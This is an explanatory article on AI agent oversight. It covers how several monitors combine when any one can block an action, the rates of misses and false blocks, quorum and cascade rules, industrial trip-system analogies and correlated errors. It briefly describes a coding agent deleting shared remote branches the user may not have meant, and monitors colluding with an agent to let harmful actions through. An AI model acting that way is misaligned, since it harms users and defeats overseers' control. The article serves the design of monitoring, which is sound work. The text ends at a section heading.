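# AI agent oversight in which any one monitor can block an action

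## What does it mean that any monitor can block an agent's action?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it run commands, edit files, send messages or buy things. Companies that deploy agents usually put monitors between the model and its tools. A monitor is a model, a classifier or a fixed rule that judges an action the agent proposes, before or after it runs. When there are several monitors, someone has to decide in advance what happens if they disagree. Under the any-monitor rule, one objection is enough to block an action or pass it to a human. This lowers the chance that a harmful action gets through, but it also stops more harmless actions.

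### One deletion, three monitors

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case from an internal incident log that illustrates the rule. A user asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work in a software project. Local branches sit on one person's machine, while remote branches sit on a server that the team shares. The agent listed the remote branches, picked those whose names matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the local ones.

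Suppose three monitors check this command before it takes effect. Each exists in a current product, though the combination is hypothetical. The first is a fixed rule on the server. GitHub's *About protected branches* describes how a team can mark a branch as protected, after which GitHub by default refuses to delete it. The second is a language model that reads the user's messages and the agent's command and judges whether the user authorised the command. The third is a rule, written by the user, that requires human approval before every push. Anthropic documents this kind of rule for Claude Code. It applies here because Git, the version-control program, deletes a remote branch through a push.

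If the agent's pattern matched a protected branch, such as the one the team releases from, the server rule blocks the deletion of that branch, whatever the other two monitors decide. If the pattern matched only unprotected branches, the server rule does not apply, but the language model blocks the command because the request was vague, the deletion is destructive, and the user's message didn't mention the shared copies. If the user had plainly asked to delete last spring's remote branches, the language model would have no reason to block the command, but the push rule would still hold it for the user to approve or refuse. If nobody had written the push rule, the deletion would run without that approval.

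### How monitors err

*One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) gives a formal definition of a monitor that covers all three. A monitor is a machine with a set of states Q, a starting state, a set Σ of possible observations, and two functions. The function δ takes the current state q and a new observation σ and returns the next state, δ(q, σ). The function λ takes that state and returns either a verdict or no verdict.

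Most of the trouble comes from Σ. Ferrando proves that if two histories look the same to a monitor but require different answers, no monitor with that view can be right about both. It can refuse both, but then it also refuses the safe one. The server rule in the example uses the branch name and the account's permissions, without access to the conversation. The language model receives the conversation, but Anthropic withholds the output of the agent's tools from it because that output can contain hostile instructions. The model therefore cannot check whether a branch name came from a real listing or the agent invented it.

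Many monitors return a score rather than a yes or no, and object to an action if its score reaches a set threshold. If a monitor puts the chance that a deletion is harmful at 0.3, a threshold of 0.5 allows it and a threshold of 0.2 blocks it. Lowering the threshold blocks more harmful actions but also more harmless ones. For a monitor that returns no score, instructions can serve a similar purpose. For example, Anthropic tells the first stage of its classifier to err on the side of blocking.

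A false block occurs when a monitor blocks a harmless action, and a miss occurs when no monitor stops a harmful one. Engineers usually report these as the false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless actions blocked, and the false-negative rate, which is the share of harmful actions let through. Whether an action is harmful can depend on facts outside the command. If the user did mean to include the remote branches, and nobody needed them, then stopping the deletion was a false block, even though the command is identical to the harmful one.

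To work out how many alerts will be right, an operator needs a monitor's detection rate, its false-alarm rate and the base rate, which is the share of all proposed actions that are harmful. *StepShield* (2026), a study of when to intervene on rogue agents, does this calculation for two monitors on a test set in which 8.1 percent of cases were rogue. A language model acting as judge caught 95.4 percent of the rogue cases and falsely flagged 5.6 percent of the others. In 1,000 cases, that means about 77 correct alerts and 51 false ones, so about 60 percent of its alerts were right. A monitor built on fixed patterns caught 86 percent of the rogue cases but also flagged 78 percent of the harmless ones, so 91 percent of its alerts were false.

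*StepShield* treats 8.1 percent as a realistic base rate, which looks high for ordinary work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that only 0.8 percent of agents' actions through the company's public interface appeared to be irreversible, including ordinary ones such as emailing a customer. Reversible actions can also be harmful, so the share of harmful actions could be higher than 0.8 percent. But if one case in 1,000 were harmful, fewer than 2 in 100 of the better monitor's alerts would be correct.

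### What an objection can do, and when

A monitor can object to an action without blocking it. The mildest response is to log the action. GitHub's *About rulesets* describes an "Evaluate" mode, which records actions that would have broken a rule but lets them through, so that a team can try the rule out before enforcing it. A stronger response is to warn the agent. *MAS-Guard* (Kachuee, Htut and colleagues, 2026), which presents a research system for single agents and teams of agents, calls this response "reflection". The agent receives the monitor's feedback and can correct its course, but the monitor doesn't block it.

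Escalating an action means passing it to a human or a more careful reviewer to decide. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes a system that suspends the agent, registers the request with someone of higher authority, and resumes the agent only when an answer arrives. Blocking an action means stopping it from running, which seldom ends the agent's work. Claude Code returns the refusal to the agent with the reason, and the agent looks for another way. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the system stops the agent and escalates to the human.

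A monitor can block an action or escalate it for approval only if it gives its verdict before the action happens. Ferrando distinguishes boundaries where the system holds an operation while it consults the monitors from boundaries where it only observes. A verdict that arrives after the system has sent the operation cannot prevent it. Claude Code has both kinds of boundary. Its users can attach their own checks, which Anthropic calls hooks. A hook that runs before a tool call can deny the call, but one that runs because a file has changed is too late to stop the change. Once the remote branches are gone, a monitor can still raise the alarm, and a colleague who has a copy may be able to restore them.

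A system that waits for its monitors also needs a rule for when one never answers. A system that fails open lets the action run, and one that fails closed stops it. Claude Code does both, depending on the type of hook. If a hook relies on a tool server that is not connected, the action goes ahead, but if a callback set up through Anthropic's developer kit times out, the call stops. Under an any-monitor rule that fails closed, a crashed monitor has the same effect as one that objects. Ferrando describes a related problem. A monitor that checks whether the agent has *ever* made a forbidden request will stay in its violation state after the system has blocked that request. If every violation leads to a block, the monitor will then reject acceptable requests for the rest of the task.

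### The alternatives

The table compares the any-monitor rule with four other ways to decide. Its last column covers the case where only the language model, one of the three monitors in the example, objects to the deletion.

| Rule | The system stops an action if | The deletion, with one objection |
|---|---|---|
| Any-monitor rule | at least one monitor objects | stops |
| Single monitor | the only monitor objects | stops if the language model is that monitor |
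| Quorum rule | at least k of n monitors object | runs, if k is 2 or 3 |
| Unanimous objection | all n monitors object | runs |
| Cascade | a cautious first monitor flags it and a more careful second one confirms | goes to the second monitor, if the language model comes first |

The any-monitor rule is the quorum rule with k = 1, and unanimous objection is the quorum rule with k = n. The word "unanimous" can be confusing because the any-monitor rule also requires all monitors to agree, but to allow an action rather than to block it.

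OpenAI's coding agent Codex has a mode close to the single-monitor design. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a setup in which most actions run inside a sandbox, a walled-off area where the agent can do only limited damage, and one separate agent approves or denies each action that would reach outside it. Anthropic's classifier is a cascade, in which a quick filter flags actions generously and a slower check decides whether to block the flagged ones. A two-stage cascade blocks the same actions as a rule that both monitors must flag an action to stop it, but it saves money because the slow stage seldom runs.

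The any-monitor rule is older than AI agents. Axiomatics' *Combining algorithm* describes "deny overrides", an option in the access-control standard XACML under which one denial prevails over any number of permissions. GitHub applies the strictest version of a rule when several rulesets cover the same branch. Claude Code follows the highest-ranked answer from its hooks, in this order: deny, defer (pause until an outside program responds), ask, allow. MAS-Guard does the same with block, confirmation, reflection and allow. Kachuee and colleagues chose this ordering because it is predictable and needs no further model to settle disagreements between monitors.

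### Why let one objection decide?

The plainest reason to let any monitor block an action is that different monitors detect different dangers. Ferrando tested this with an agent workflow that repairs faults in a computer system and then sends out a report. One monitor tracked the order of events and allowed a repair only if there had been an approval within the last six steps and a saved checkpoint within the last three. The other checked the report's text and destination. Ferrando ran seven scripted sequences containing 34 requests, six of them unsafe. With no monitor, all six went through. Alone, the event monitor missed two, a report to an unapproved address and a secret that someone had labelled harmless. The report monitor missed two others, a repair without approval and a repair whose approval was too old. When both were active and either could block, they stopped all six unsafe requests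 and none of the 28 safe ones.

The result is clean because Ferrando scripted the requests, gave the monitors exact rules, and set them up so that what they could see hardly overlapped. It demonstrates the mechanism but does not show how often monitors complement each other in real work, where many of them are language models making judgement calls. Requiring two monitors to agree before blocking would still have lost the benefit, because for most of the unsafe requests, only one monitor was in a position to notice the problem.

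The other reason is that a company may not know which of its monitors is competent or, if the monitors are themselves capable AI models, which is trustworthy. The LessWrong post *Control protocols don't always need to know which models are* proposes combining monitors of differing trustworthiness in this situation, and the any-monitor rule is the most cautious way to combine them. If one monitor out of three is sound, its objection is enough to block an action, and nobody has to know beforehand which one it is. Under majority voting, the two bad monitors can outvote the good one.

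### What the rule brings with it

The same property works against the deployer when the only monitor that blocks an action is wrong. Every monitor adds its own false blocks, and no other monitor can cancel them. Kachuee and colleagues therefore look for the lowest rate of successful attacks that keeps the agent's success on harmless tasks within the statistical margin of an agent with no monitors. MAS-Guard met that condition in their tests, so letting any monitor block an action need not make an agent much less useful, but they had tuned the monitors' instructions at length.

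If monitors escalate actions instead of blocking them, people have to review them. The audit budget, meaning the number of actions that humans or expensive reviewers can examine in a given time, is small compared with the number agents take, and people lose attention before they run out of time. Users of Claude Code approve 97 percent of the permission prompts they see, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In an experiment, paid testers refused about 17 percent of planted dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5 percent after fifty or more prompts.

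The rule also relies on a second monitor catching what the first one misses. This fails if their errors are correlated, meaning they err on the same cases more often than chance would produce. The three monitors inside each MAS-Guard agent are three sets of instructions to the same language model, a common and economical arrangement but an obvious source of shared blind spots. Collusion is worse, because monitors act together, or one acts with the agent, to let through what they should stop. If no monitor objects, the rule does not block the action.

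Finally, a block may be hard to undo. An override is a human decision that reverses a block or that halts, corrects or changes the system, and whether one exists depends on how the software is configured. GitHub exempts administrators from branch protection by default, but a team can remove the exemption. Without an override, one faulty monitor can preserve the status quo, which is whatever continues when no action is approved. This hardly matters for the old branches, which take up little space on a server, but a leaked password that the agent was trying to revoke would keep working.

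## How do misses and false blocks change as monitors are added?

When any monitor can block an action, how much another monitor changes misses and false blocks depends on the monitors' error rates and how often they err on the same actions. The arithmetic is simplest if they err independently, meaning that when one monitor misses a harmful action, another is no more or less likely to miss it, and likewise for objections to harmless actions.

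### Misses multiply, false blocks nearly add

Call the share of harmful actions that monitor i lets pass mᵢ, and the share of harmless actions it objects to fᵢ. A harmful action runs only if all n monitors let it pass, so under independence

combined miss rate = m₁ × m₂ × … × mₙ

A harmless action runs only if no monitor objects. Monitor i leaves it alone with probability 1 − fᵢ, so

combined false-block rate = 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) … (1 − fₙ)

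When the individual rates are small, this comes to slightly less than their sum.

Doctors use the same formulas when they combine two tests and treat a patient as ill if either is positive. A test's sensitivity is the share of ill patients it detects. Radiopaedia, an online reference for radiologists, gives the combined sensitivity of two tests with sensitivities a and b as a + b − ab. If each test detects 80 percent of ill patients, the two together detect 0.8 + 0.8 − 0.64 = 96 percent, and the share missed falls from 20 percent to 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 percent.

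Suppose three independent monitors each catch 80 percent of harmful actions and wrongly object to 1 percent of harmless ones. If any one monitor can block an action, the miss rate is 0.2³ = 0.8 percent and the false-block rate is 1 − 0.99³ = 2.97 percent. Under a two-of-three quorum, at least two monitors must object to block an action, so a harmful action runs if two or more miss it. All three miss it with probability 0.008, and exactly two with probability 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 = 0.096, so the miss rate is 10.4 percent. The false-block rate falls to 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03 percent.

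The last two columns of the table apply these rates to 100,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful.

| Rule | Misses | False blocks | Harmful actions that run | Harmless actions stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 20% | 1% | 20 | 999 |
| Any of three | 0.8% | 2.97% | 0.8 | 2,967 |
| Two of three | 10.4% | 0.03% | 10.4 | 30 |
| All three | 48.8% | 0.0001% | 48.8 | 0.1 |

The quorum lets through thirteen times as many harmful actions as the any-monitor rule but makes about a hundredth as many false blocks. About 3% of the actions stopped under the any-monitor rule are harmful, compared with 75% under the quorum.

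The number of false blocks for each additional miss prevented also rises with every monitor. The next table uses the same 100,000 actions and shows only what each new monitor adds.

| Monitor added | Combined misses | Combined false blocks | Further harmful actions stopped | Further false blocks | False blocks per harmful action stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20% | 1.00% | 80 | 999 | 12 |
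| Second | 4% | 1.99% | 16 | 989 | 62 |
| Third | 0.8% | 2.97% | 3.2 | 979 | 306 |
| Fourth | 0.16% | 3.94% | 0.64 | 969 | 1,515 |

A new monitor can help only by catching harmful actions that all the earlier ones missed, and there are soon very few of those. But nearly all the harmless actions still get past the earlier monitors, and the new one could wrongly block any of them.

Running the monitors one after another and stopping at the first block saves little money. On a harmless action, the second monitor still runs 99 percent of the time and the third 98 percent, so an average of 2.97 monitors run instead of 3.

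### What holds without independence

Monitors seldom err independently, but the combined false-block rate has limits that hold however their errors are correlated. It can't be lower than the largest fᵢ, because the any-monitor rule blocks every harmless action that any one monitor blocks. It can't be higher than the sum of all the fᵢ, because a harmless action blocked by several monitors counts as only one false block. For the three monitors, these limits are 1 and 3 percent. The independence formula gives 2.97 percent, so correlated errors can raise the rate by at most 0.03 percentage points above that figure, and may lower it.

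The miss rate can vary far more than the false-block rate. It can be as high as 20 percent here, since the rule can't miss more than the best single monitor does, and as low as zero if the monitors never miss the same action. The 0.8 percent figure depends entirely on the assumption that the monitors are independent. An operator who wrongly assumes this will be roughly right about false blocks but may be badly wrong about misses.

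*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) provides a check on the first pair of limits. Karne took seven monitors that judge requests to a chatbot, set each to flag 1 percent of 10,000 ordinary prompts, and combined them in all 21 pairs. Each pair flagged a prompt if either monitor did. The limits for two such monitors are 1 and 2 percent, and the pairs flagged between 1.5 and 1.9 percent of the prompts.

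*Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gosmar and Dahl, 2025) tested two kinds of monitor on 1,000 synthetic messages between AI agents, half of them attacks. Four text-matching rules flagged 130 of the 500 attacks and 50 of the 500 harmless messages. A language model, Gemma 4 12B, flagged 419 attacks and 57 harmless messages. If their errors had been independent, flagging every message that either monitor flagged would have missed 60 attacks and produced about 101 false alarms. The combination actually missed 81 attacks and produced 84 false alarms. It missed as many attacks as the model alone, the most it could have missed, because the rules caught no attack that the model had missed. Adding the rules to the model therefore only added 27 false alarms.

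Adding the rules and a check on senders' behaviour had a different effect with Qwen3 8B, a second language model that seldom raised an alarm. The number of attacks detected rose from 217 to 276, and false alarms rose from 11 to 58. The increase in false alarms might be smaller in practice, because Gosmar and Dahl wrote many of the harmless messages to contain phrases that the rules search for. When they let only the two most precise rules raise an alarm by themselves and left everything else to Gemma 4, the 27 extra false alarms disappeared and no detections were lost.

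Without such pruning, a wrong objection stands. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) describes a guard for agents' tool calls that consults a language model when its fixed rules give an uncertain verdict. The guard then keeps the more severe verdict, so the language model can turn a warning into a block but can't release an action that the rules have held for review.

### False blocks over a whole task

An agent may take hundreds of actions in one task, so even a low rate of false blocks per action can add up. At 2.97 percent, an agent that takes 200 harmless actions will have 5.9 of them blocked on average, whether the errors are spread evenly or clustered. If errors are independent from one action to the next, the chance of finishing the task without a false block is 0.9703²⁰⁰, or about 1 in 400. The chance would be 13 percent with a single monitor and 94 percent with the two-of-three quorum.

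In practice, false blocks cluster, since an agent that tries a slight variation on a blocked command will probably be blocked again for the same reason. More tasks then finish without a false block, but the tasks that are affected get more of them. An agent doing nothing wrong would reach Claude Code's limit of twenty refusals in a session after about 670 actions on average under the three example monitors, compared with 2,000 under one.

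One response is to set the false-alarm target per task instead of per action. *CheckVLA* (2026), which presents a monitor for robots that move around and handle objects, sets a target of 4.8 percent for the share of normal episodes with at least one false alarm, and uses the rate per step only as a diagnostic. Without training examples of harmless variation, such as changes in appearance, the monitor exceeded the target, raising a false alarm in 6.2 percent of episodes.

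### Making each monitor slower to object

An operator can add monitors without increasing false blocks by raising every monitor's threshold. Statisticians face the same problem when they run many tests and want to limit the chance that any of them gives a false positive, and they have two standard corrections. If α is the acceptable chance that any of the n monitors blocks falsely, the Bonferroni correction allows each monitor a chance of α/n. The Šidák correction allows each one 1 − (1 − α)^(1/n), which is slightly higher.

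The choice between Bonferroni and Šidák depends on whether the operator is willing to assume that the monitors are independent. Bonferroni follows from the upper limit above (the combined rate never exceeds the sum), so it holds under any dependence. Šidák inverts the formula for independent monitors. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, notes that the Šidák level controls the combined rate when the detectors are independent, and that arbitrary dependence calls for Bonferroni. The two barely differ for three monitors and a combined rate of 1 percent, where Bonferroni allows each monitor 0.333 percent and Šidák allows 0.334 percent.

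How much a stricter threshold increases misses depends on how the monitors' scores are distributed. The following calculation for the three example monitors assumes normal distributions with the same spread for harmless and harmful actions, with scores measured in standard deviations from the harmless mean.

1. One percent of harmless scores lie above 2.326, so that is the original threshold.
2. The monitor misses 20 percent of harmful actions. In a normal distribution, 20 percent of values lie more than 0.842 below the mean, so the mean harmful score is 2.326 + 0.842 = 3.168.
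3. To object to only 0.334 percent of harmless actions, each monitor needs a threshold of 2.712.
4. That threshold is 0.456 below the harmful mean, so each monitor now misses 32.4 percent of harmful actions instead of 20.
5. All three miss the same harmful action with probability 0.324³, which is about 3.4 percent.

With false blocks held at 1 percent, three monitors together miss 3.4 percent of harmful actions, compared with 20 percent for one monitor, even though each of the three catches fewer harmful actions than the single monitor does.

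Applying the same method to the other voting rules weakens the case for the any-monitor rule. A quorum seldom produces false blocks, so its monitors can use much lower thresholds while keeping the total false-block rate within 1 percent.

| Rule, with 1% false blocks in total | Each monitor may wrongly object to | Each monitor misses | Combined misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 1% | 20% | 20% |
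| Any of three | 0.33% | 32% | 3.4% |
| Two of three | 5.9% | 5.4% | 0.9% |
| All three | 21.5% | 0.9% | 2.6% |

When monitors are equally good, independent and looking for the same thing, the two-of-three rule performs best of the three combinations and the any-monitor rule performs worst. Averaging the three scores and applying one threshold would do even better, with misses under 0.1 percent. If the monitors are interchangeable, an operator who can adjust thresholds has little statistical reason to let a single monitor block an action.

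The ranking reverses when the monitors look for different things, as Ferrando's two did. Suppose only one of the three can recognise a certain kind of harmful action, and to the other two it looks like any harmless one. With the thresholds in the table, the any-monitor rule misses about 32 percent of such actions. Two-of-three misses about 89 percent, because at least one of the other two monitors must flag the action by chance.

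Karne's measurements show how far real monitors can fall short of the normal model. Karne tested monitors on 344 harmful requests that a chatbot refused when they were worded bluntly but answered when they were worded more softly. At a false-positive rate of 1 percent, the best single monitor, gpt-oss-safeguard, missed 153 of them. Karne then tested pairs in which either monitor could flag a request, raising the thresholds to keep each pair's combined false-positive rate at 1 percent. Even the best pair missed 163, and all seven monitors together missed 184.

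Shared mistakes explain only part of this. The best pair would still have let 149 requests through if its members' misses had been independent, hardly fewer than gpt-oss-safeguard alone. Most of the loss came from the stricter thresholds. Halving the false-positive rate from 1 to 0.5 percent raised the number of requests that the WildGuard monitor let through by a quarter, and raised gpt-oss-safeguard's by nearly half. Karne also gave both members of a pair the same false-positive allowance, which left less for the stronger one. The Bonferroni argument works for any allowances that add up to 1 percent, equal or not. A fixed rule that never blocks harmless actions needs no allowance, so the other monitors can share the full 1 percent.

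Small allowances are also hard to verify. An operator would have to see a monitor pass about 900 harmless actions in a row to be 95 percent confident that it wrongly objects to less than a third of a percent of such actions. For an allowance of 1 percent, 300 are enough. *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* (2026) shows the effect of having too little data. Its method looks for signs that a language model is deteriorating by tracking five measurements taken inside the model. It raises an alarm if any of them moves too far up or down, so there are ten tests, each with a tenth of the total allowance. On healthy models set aside for checking, the tests still gave too many false alarms for the guarantee to hold. In a simulation with twelve independent measurements, thresholds that gave no false alarms on two calibration series had individual false-alarm rates of 4 to 58 percent on new data, and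 together they raised a false alarm 98.5 percent of the time.

Even a carefully measured threshold can produce more false alarms on traffic that differs from what the operator measured. Karne's monitors, set to flag 1 percent of one collection of ordinary prompts, flagged 2.0 to 3.6 percent of another. Leong found that false alarms from a detector of changes in classifier scores rose 5.4-fold on mixed production traffic until it was recalibrated. If the false-block rate of each of the three example monitors rose from 1 to 3 percent, the combined rate would rise from 2.97 to 8.7 percent.

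On long tasks, operators have to accept some false blocks, because correcting the thresholds enough to nearly eliminate them would let most harmful actions through. If an operator wanted only a 1 percent chance of any false block over the whole 200-action task, each of the three monitors could wrongly object to only about one harmless action in 60,000. Under the normal model, each monitor would then miss 84 percent of harmful actions, and the three together would miss about 59 percent, far more than one monitor misses at its original threshold.

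### Trip systems in industry

Engineers who design emergency shutdowns for chemical plants and pipelines have dealt with this trade-off for decades. They call it a dangerous failure when a sensor fault leaves the plant running when it should stop, which corresponds to a miss. A spurious trip stops the plant when nothing is wrong, which corresponds to a false block. In a "k-out-of-n" arrangement, at least k of the n devices must signal for a shutdown to trigger it, so the any-monitor rule is one-out-of-n.

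Kenexis' *Comparison of Voting Arrangements in SIS* uses electrical switches to explain the common arrangements for a safety instrumented system (SIS), the equipment that shuts down a plant. The plant runs as long as current flows, and a switch opens to signal a shutdown. In one-out-of-two, the switches are in series, so either can stop the plant. If one switch's contacts weld shut, the other can still stop the plant, but a loose wire in either stops it needlessly. In two-out-of-two, the switches are in parallel, so both must open to stop the plant. One loose wire then doesn't stop it, but one welded contact prevents any shutdown. Two-out-of-three uses three switches with two contacts each, wired so that any two switches can stop the plant.

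Kenexis compares them using the probability that the system fails when needed and the rate of spurious trips. *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*, by Lundteigen and Rausand, teaches engineering students that a k-out-of-n system can tolerate n − k dangerous failures and k − 1 spurious ones. The last two columns apply this rule.

| Arrangement | Fails when needed | Spurious trips per hour | Dangerous failures absorbed | Spurious failures absorbed |
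|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-out-of-one | 3.3% | 4.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 0 | 0 |
| One-out-of-two | 0.14% | 9.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 | 0 |
| Two-out-of-two | 6.6% | 2.9 × 10⁻⁹ | 0 | 1 |
| Two-out-of-three | 0.43% | 8.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 1 | 1 |

A single device trips the plant for no reason about once in 25 years. A one-out-of-two arrangement does so twice as often, but it is less than one-twentieth as likely to fail when needed. Two-out-of-three does better than a single device in both respects. According to Kenexis, this is why it is popular where a plant needs high safety and can't tolerate one-out-of-two's false trips.

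The tolerances for misses and false blocks always add up to n − 1. Each extra device lets the system tolerate one more failure, and the choice of k determines whether that failure can be a miss or a false block. Under the any-monitor rule, all of the tolerance is for misses. In *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae*, Ye (2020) describes the same symmetry in terms of the devices that must work correctly. A system that needs k of n devices to act for safety needs n − k + 1 of them to stay inactive to avoid a spurious trip. Ye points out that a widely used industry report gets this wrong for two-out-of-four.

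Squaring one device's 3.3 percent failure rate gives 0.11 percent, yet Kenexis gives 0.14 percent for one-out-of-two. Ye's formulas account for the gap. A hidden fault becomes more likely the longer a device goes without a test, and both devices age together, so their chances of a fault peak at the same time. Multiplying their average failure rates therefore gives too low a figure, even if the failures are independent at each moment. The same multiplication gives too low a figure for AI monitors when some harmful actions are harder for every monitor to catch. If the three example monitors each missed 5 percent of one half of harmful actions and 35 percent of the other half, each would still miss 20 percent overall. Together they would miss about 2.1 percent, rather than the 0.8 percent found by multiplying their overall miss rates.

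Second, the spurious-trip rate for two-out-of-three implies one false shutdown in 13,000 years, which is hard to believe. The figure leaves out events that affect all devices at once. Ye's formula accounts for these by adding β times the single-device rate to every arrangement with k of 2 or more, where β is the share of failures that have a common cause. Even a β of 1 percent would add 4.5 × 10⁻⁸ trips per hour, five times the rate in the table. A quorum of monitors has the same weakness, because one misleading phrase in a harmless command can make two monitors object at once.

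Industrial practice also treats spurious trips as a safety problem. The standard IEC 61511 requires designers to state the highest spurious-trip rate they will accept for each safety function. Ye gives lost production as one reason for limiting them, but also warns that operators who stop trusting a shutdown system may bypass it, and that people can make mistakes during every restart.

### When should one objection decide?

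Reliability engineering shows how the rates of misses and false blocks change as monitors are added, but not which arrangement is best. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, the economists Sah and Stiglitz (1986) studied that question for organisations that sometimes misjudge which projects to take on. They compared a hierarchy, in which a project goes ahead only if every level approves it, with what they call a polyarchy, in which several independent firms can each take it on, so one approval is enough. If we treat a project as an agent's action, and approval as a monitor not objecting, the hierarchy is the any-monitor rule.

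Let p be the probability that one decision-maker approves a given project. With two of them, the hierarchy accepts it with probability p² and the polyarchy with probability 2p − p². The difference, 2p(1 − p), is the probability that one approves and the other doesn't. A polyarchy therefore accepts more good projects and more bad ones, and the choice between the two depends entirely on projects with mixed reviews. The 1985 working paper by Sah and Stiglitz gives the condition. If a share α of projects are good, a good one gains z₁, a bad one loses z₂, and a decision-maker approves them with probabilities p₁ and p₂, the hierarchy does better when

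(1 − α) z₂ p₂(1 − p₂) > α z₁ p₁(1 − p₁)

Two of the example monitors each have p₁ = 0.99 and p₂ = 0.2. They disagree about 32 percent of harmful actions and 1.98 percent of harmless ones. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, they disagree about roughly 62 harmless actions for every harmful one. Letting either monitor block, rather than requiring both to object, is therefore worth it if a miss does more than 62 times as much harm as a false block. The harm from a false block is difficult to estimate.

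This assumes that decision-makers judge in the same way under both systems. Sah and Stiglitz also let them adapt their standards, and found that members of a hierarchy should approve more readily, since someone else will check, while firms in a polyarchy should be more conservative. Similarly, if one AI monitor's objection is enough to block an action, each monitor should be slower to object, which is the reasoning behind the Bonferroni correction. Adaptation can also change which system performs better. With fixed standards, a poorer mix of projects favours the hierarchy. But in an example where the standards adapt and good and bad projects have equal stakes, the polyarchy earns more when fewer than half the projects are good. In the comparison above, the two-of-three quorum likewise overtook the any-monitor rule once its monitors could change their thresholds.

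Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, extended the analysis to committees of n members in which k must approve. Majority rule is best when members are equally likely to make either error and a project picked at random would on average break even. Neither condition holds here, because nearly all agents' actions are harmless and the example monitors miss far more often than they wrongly object. For the three monitors with their original thresholds and one harmful action in 1,000, two-of-three is best under Sah and Stiglitz's condition as long as a miss is between about 0.8 and 306 times as bad as a false block. Above 306, one objection should be enough to block an action. If one action in 100 were harmful, the any-monitor rule would be best from about 30.

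Adding a fourth monitor raises the 306 to 1,515. More generally, Sah and Stiglitz find that as a committee grows, the best number of required approvals also grows, but more slowly than the committee. Whatever the stakes, once there are enough monitors, a lone objection is more likely to be noise than a reason to stop. Their result assumes that all members judge the same question equally well. That assumption fails when only one monitor can recognise some danger, and that monitor will usually be the only one to object.

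## Do different monitors make different mistakes?

Most evidence on how much monitors' errors overlap comes from language models that answer exam questions or grade text. These models err on the same cases far more often than they would by chance. Overlap also has a benefit, because monitors block fewer harmless actions in total when they wrongly object to the same ones.

### The arithmetic of overlap

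If two monitors have miss rates m₁ and m₂, the share of harmful actions that both miss is

joint miss rate = m₁m₂ + ρ √(m₁(1 − m₁) m₂(1 − m₂))

The term m₁m₂ is the rate at which both monitors would miss a harmful action if they were independent, and ρ is the correlation between their misses. To calculate ρ, an operator gives each monitor a 1 for every harmful action it misses and a 0 for every one it catches, then takes the ordinary correlation coefficient of the two lists. It is 0 if the monitors are independent, 1 if they miss exactly the same actions, and negative if each tends to catch what the other misses. The formula only rearranges the definition of correlation, so it holds for any two monitors that judge the same actions. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) uses the formula to work out when a second safeguard is worth adding.

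For two monitors that each miss 20 percent, the square root is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, so the joint miss rate is 0.04 + 0.16ρ. The same formula, applied to false-block rates, gives the share of harmless actions that both monitors wrongly block. The combined false-block rate under the any-monitor rule is the sum of the two monitors' rates minus that share. The table assumes each monitor wrongly blocks 1 percent of harmless actions.

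| Correlation | Harmful actions both miss | Harmless actions that either blocks |
|---|---|---|
| ρ = 0 | 4% | 1.99% |
| ρ = 0.5 | 12% | 1.50% |
| ρ = 1 | 20% | 1% |

At a correlation of 0.5, the second monitor prevents half as many misses as an independent one would, but it also adds half as many false blocks. As long as misses and false blocks are equally correlated, the second monitor still adds 62 false blocks for each additional harmful action it stops, the same as the earlier figure. That number doubles to 124 if only misses are correlated at 0.5, and halves to 31 if only false blocks are.

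ρ can be low even when one monitor misses every attack that the other misses, because it can reach 1 only if both have the same miss rate. In Gosmar and Dahl's test, the text-matching rules missed far more attacks than Gemma 4 and caught none that it had missed, yet ρ comes to only 0.26. Comparing the joint miss rate with the better monitor's miss rate is safer. If the two are equal, the other monitor catches no attacks that the better one misses.

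Small correlations also matter more as monitors are added. In the earlier example, where half of the harmful actions are harder for every monitor to catch, each pair of monitors has a ρ of 0.14. Three monitors together then miss 2.1 percent of harmful actions, compared with 0.8 percent if their errors were independent.

### Common causes

In engineering, a common-cause failure occurs when several components fail for one shared reason. The University of Idaho's *Common cause failures* lists vibration, temperature, contaminants, miscalibration and improper maintenance as typical causes, and warns that a reliability model that ignores such failures can dangerously underestimate risk. If a technician calibrates three pressure sensors against the same faulty gauge, all three will give wrong readings, and adding a fourth calibrated the same way would not help.

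The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps a database of common-cause failures at nuclear plants. Its definition of these failures includes components that have not yet failed but have a defect that would have made them fail if a signal had arrived. AI monitors can share defects like this for a long time, because harmful actions are rare and a blind spot has no effect until a harmful action falls within it.

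Separately written programs can fail on the same inputs. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program and a voting component takes the majority answer. The method relies on the versions failing independently, as Knight and Leveson point out in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. In *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) examined 27 versions that programmers at two universities had written from one specification. Each version was extremely reliable, but two or more failed on the same input substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

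AI monitors have more ways to share a flaw than those programs did. Two monitors may be the same model with different instructions, or different models trained on much of the same text. They may also lack the same information, such as whether a branch name came from a real listing. Monitors can share these flaws without deliberately coordinating.

### How often language models err together

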